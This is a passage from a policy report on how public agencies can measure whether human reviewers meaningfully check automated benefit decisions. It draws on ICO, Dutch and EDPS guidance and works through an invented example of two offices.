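The UK regulator, the ICO, has not finalised its guidance on the new rules. It published a draft, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), in March 2026, consulted on it until 29 May, and still called the guidance "forthcoming" in its November report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026). In the draft, the ICO distinguishes human involvement before a decision from human intervention afterwards, when someone asks for a review, and says that neither may be tokenistic. It recommends recording how the person carried out the later review and monitoring how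 often reviewers change challenged decisions. It also warns that spot checks do not satisfy the right to human intervention, because the person affected must be able to start the review.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their outputs and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation has postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is August 2028.

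### What regulators suggest measuring

In its draft guidance, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) suggests that counting how often a reviewer rejects the algorithm's outcome is a simple starting point for further investigation. It also suggests giving reviewers feedback on their accuracy, planting misleading data or outputs, regularly giving reviewers a case to decide without the algorithm, and tracking complaints and objections. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists override rates among the metrics in that version.

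In a September 2025 paper, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this could reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises questions about whether officers were using their own judgment. It considers standard metrics for human oversight urgently needed.

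In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Its metrics include the error detection rate, override frequency, reaction time and agreement between reviewers. The checklist also covers planting anomalies, periodically making decisions without the system, and auditing a sample of logs. The EDPS did not design it for formal compliance assessments.

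Neither the Dutch draft nor the two EDPS documents set a minimum override rate or a pass mark for catching errors. The draft also sets no minimum review time, because the time needed depends on the decision. Leaving out a minimum override rate makes sense, since the right rate depends on how often the system is wrong.

The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of the share of logs to sample, but the number of wrong suggestions in the sample matters more than the percentage. If a system is wrong 4% of the time, a 10% sample of 6,000 decisions would include about 24 wrong suggestions, while a 10% sample of 200 would probably include one or none.

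### Comparing the measures

The table compares the measures an agency could use.

| Measure | Records needed | Reference answer needed? | What it misses | How staff or managers could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or override rate | Suggestion, final decision | No | Whether the overrides were right | Staff override a few cases at random |
| Review time and opened files | Software logs | No | Careless reading, and reading outside the software | Staff leave files open |
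| Switch rate | Initial judgment, suggestion, final decision | No | Errors the reviewer and system share from the start | Staff stick to their first answer |
| Weight of advice | Same, as numbers | Only to find the best weight | Whether moving was right | Staff always split the difference |
| Edit distance | Draft, final text | No | Whether the edits fixed anything | Staff reword the greeting |
| Reversals on appeal | Appeal results | The appeal decision serves as one | People who don't appeal | Managers make appeals harder |
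| Wrong acceptance rate in a blind sample | Suggestion, final decision, blind second decision | Yes | Errors the second official also makes | Managers leave out difficult files |
| Planted errors caught | Test files, final decision | Yes, known in advance | Errors unlike the planted ones | Staff warn each other, or managers plant obvious errors |
| Effect of hiding suggestions | Decisions with and without the suggestion | Only to tell whether the effect is good | Whether individual reviewers check | Staff take extra care when no suggestion appears |

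The easiest measures to collect are also the easiest to game, because a reviewer can improve her override rate, review times and edit distance without understanding the files. To do well in a blind sample or catch planted errors, she generally has to notice what is wrong.

The switch rate and weight of advice are useful in research but poorly suited to daily monitoring, because reviewers would have to decide each case before seeing the suggestion. An agency could still use them on practice files.

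### A scheme in three layers

A workable scheme would combine ordinary records, a monthly blind sample and occasional planted errors.

For each unit, the agency continuously tracks how often reviewers agree with suggestions to grant and to refuse, how long they spend on short and long files, and whether they open the most important documents. For drafted letters, it tracks how often reviewers leave the outcome, facts and reasons unchanged. It should also compare these measures across groups of clients. In the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of responses to the Dutch draft, respondents warn that reviewers may follow the algorithm for one group and use their own judgment for another.

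Agreement rates and review times only help the agency decide where to look first. It might look more closely at a unit if reviewers accept the system's suggestions more often than those suggestions were correct in testing, or if they spend as long on a five-page file as on a 60-page one. The agency should not use these figures to reward or discipline anyone.

Every month, a second official decides a random sample of cases without seeing the system's suggestions. If this official's decision differs from the suggestion, or the first reviewer overrode it, a panel that also has not seen the suggestion settles the case. The results show how many wrong suggestions the first reviewers accepted and how many of their overrides were justified, and the agency can use them to update its estimate of the system's accuracy. The sample should include units whose records look fine, because careless reviewers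 can produce ordinary figures.

The EDPS warns that sampling finds errors only after decisions have taken effect and does not help people whose cases are outside the sample. So if a sample shows that the system counts one-off payments as regular income, the agency should search its other decisions for the same mistake.

Finally, a team from outside the unit plants errors among the ordinary cases, with safeguards to stop them from affecting real claimants. The planted errors can include serious mistakes too rare to turn up in a monthly sample. The agency could also hide some suggestions to see how much they influence decisions and whether reviewers can still decide without them.

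### One quarter in two offices

Suppose two offices, Harbour and Station, use the same system for yes-or-no benefit decisions. Each has 20 reviewers and decides 6,000 cases a quarter. In each office, the agency samples 200 cases a month and plants 60 errors over the quarter. All figures are invented.

| Layer | Measure | Harbour | Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Agreement rate | 96% | 96% |
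| Records | Reviewer opened the main evidence | 97% | 61% |
| Records | Median time on a long file | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Blind sample | Wrong suggestions accepted | 5 of 21 (24%) | 21 of 23 (91%) |
| Blind sample | Overrides that were right | 16 of 22 (73%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Planted errors | Errors caught | 47 of 60 (78%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |

The two offices have identical agreement rates, and the system is about 96% accurate in both, based on the blind sample. The lower bound on accepted errors is therefore about zero for each, so the agreement rate gives no reason to suspect rubber-stamping in either office.

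The other records are a reason to look at Station, but they are not enough to conclude that its staff are careless. The staff may learn the important facts by interviewing claimants, without opening the documents.

The blind sample makes that explanation much less likely. Station's reviewers accepted 21 of the 23 wrong suggestions (95% confidence interval about 73% to 98%). The interval for Harbour's reviewers is about 11% to 45%. The difference is clear even though the sample contained fewer than 25 wrong suggestions from each office.

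Station's overrides were also nearly all mistakes. Perhaps the reviewers knew that their managers were watching the override rate and rejected a few suggestions to look independent. Counting both kinds of mistake, Station's 600 sampled decisions contained 43 known errors, almost double the 23 that accepting every suggestion would have produced. Harbour's contained 11, about half the 21 that accepting every suggestion would have produced.

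The results for planted errors support the same conclusion. Harbour's reviewers caught 78% of the planted errors and 76% of the real errors in the sample, so there is no sign that the planted ones were too easy to catch.

Hiding suggestions might not have distinguished the offices. If reviewers in both would match 87% of suggestions they couldn't see, showing the suggestions would raise agreement by nine percentage points in each office. At Harbour the influence would be mostly good, because reviewers there accept corrections and still catch errors, but an agency couldn't tell this from the nine-point increase alone.

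Even Station's results do not prove rubber-stamping. Reviewers could read a file carefully and still miss an error because they don't know the rule or the screen hides an important date. The agency should check whether reviewers opened the document that contradicted each of the 21 wrong suggestions they accepted. If they had not opened it in 17 of the 21 cases, and had no other way to learn what it said, they could not have reviewed those suggestions properly. If they had opened it in 20, better training or a clearer display would probably help more than telling them to pay attention.

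The agency should also ask reviewers whether they noticed errors and signed anyway, as a third of respondents in the Polish survey usually did. A reviewer who notices an error but doesn't dare to correct it has a different problem from one who never looked, but the figures in the table would be the same for both.

The blind sample takes the most work, since someone has to decide a tenth of the office's cases again. With 50 cases a month instead of 200, the agency would need a year to find as many errors. An agency that can't run both tests should probably start with planted errors, because 60 test files give a fairly precise result quickly. But it would still need an occasional audit to know how accurate the system is.

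### When measures become targets

Once staff know that managers judge them by a measure, they may improve the number without improving the review. This is a serious problem for the override rate, which the EDPS suggests using as a key performance indicator. Managers can't tell whether the rate should rise or fall unless they also know how accurate the system is. The EDPS also warns against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. If managers set a minimum override rate, the quota can make decisions worse.

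The agency can reduce this risk by keeping the ordinary records out of performance targets. For the tests, it should always report the wrong override rate alongside the wrong acceptance rate.

Staff and managers could still try to game the tests. Reviewers might look for signs that a file is a test and rush through the rest, or a manager might ask for easy planted errors. The blind sample offers some protection, since reviewers who catch only planted errors would do badly on real ones. This protection fails if the same manager controls both tests, so someone outside the unit should draw the sample and choose the planted errors.

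### Monitoring people who cannot disagree

Reviewers may reasonably ask why the agency is testing them instead of the people who set their workload. Suppose a careful review takes 30 minutes, but a reviewer has to complete 25 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves her 18 minutes per case. The agency can tell from these figures, without planting errors, that she can't review every case carefully.

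The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm. In the Dutch consultation, respondents objected to shifting responsibility onto individual reviewers when errors often come from wider choices. They also said a reviewer's involvement can make a system seem legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account.

These are good reasons to change what the agency monitors, but it should keep monitoring, because otherwise it may never learn that the workload is impossible. It should report results by unit, alongside caseloads and review times. It should also check whether disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, as it did in the Polish job centres.

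Managers can put some remedies in place. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and the authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisals. One suggestion from the Dutch consultation is to let reviewers record disagreement with the algorithm. This would be especially useful where reviewers lack the power to change the outcome, because the agency could count the cases in which someone noticed a possible error but the decision went ahead.

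If reviewers have neither the time nor the authority to disagree, the agency should fix that before testing them with planted errors. Otherwise it will spend money confirming a problem that its staff could have reported, and they will probably see the test as an attempt to blame them.

### Should human review justify using a system?

Ben Green raises a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight expected of them, so the policies give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty system because a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies first show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the human oversight they plan. The public would then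 be able to review this case, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the system.

The three-layer scheme only partly meets this objection. It would reveal that review at Station was failing, but only after a quarter in which people had received wrong decisions. Green wants the evidence before the system goes live. An agency can get some of it by running a trial in which reviewers handle closed files with planted errors, under the same caseloads they will have after launch. It can also decide in advance what result would make it delay the launch. A trial can't fully predict how reviewers will behave after a year of mostly correct suggestions, so the agency would still need to monitor them after launch.

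One reply to Green is that unaided officials make mistakes too, and that even the least accurate chatbots improved the Los Angeles caseworkers' overall scores. A system with weak review may therefore still produce better decisions than the office made before. But this argument justifies the system by its accuracy rather than by human review, and the agency should say so. It would then have to show that the system is accurate and fair enough without reviewers. The EDPS similarly recommends that an organisation treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations, and argues that human oversight cannot make up for a fundamentally flawed system.

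For Station, this means the agency can't keep defending its decisions by saying that a person reviews each one. If the unopened documents confirm that no real review took place, it has to make the review work or accept that its decisions are in effect automated. In the UK, the people affected by significant decisions would then be entitled to the safeguards for automated decisions, including a review by someone who reads the file. In the EU, the agency might need a specific law to continue making decisions this way.
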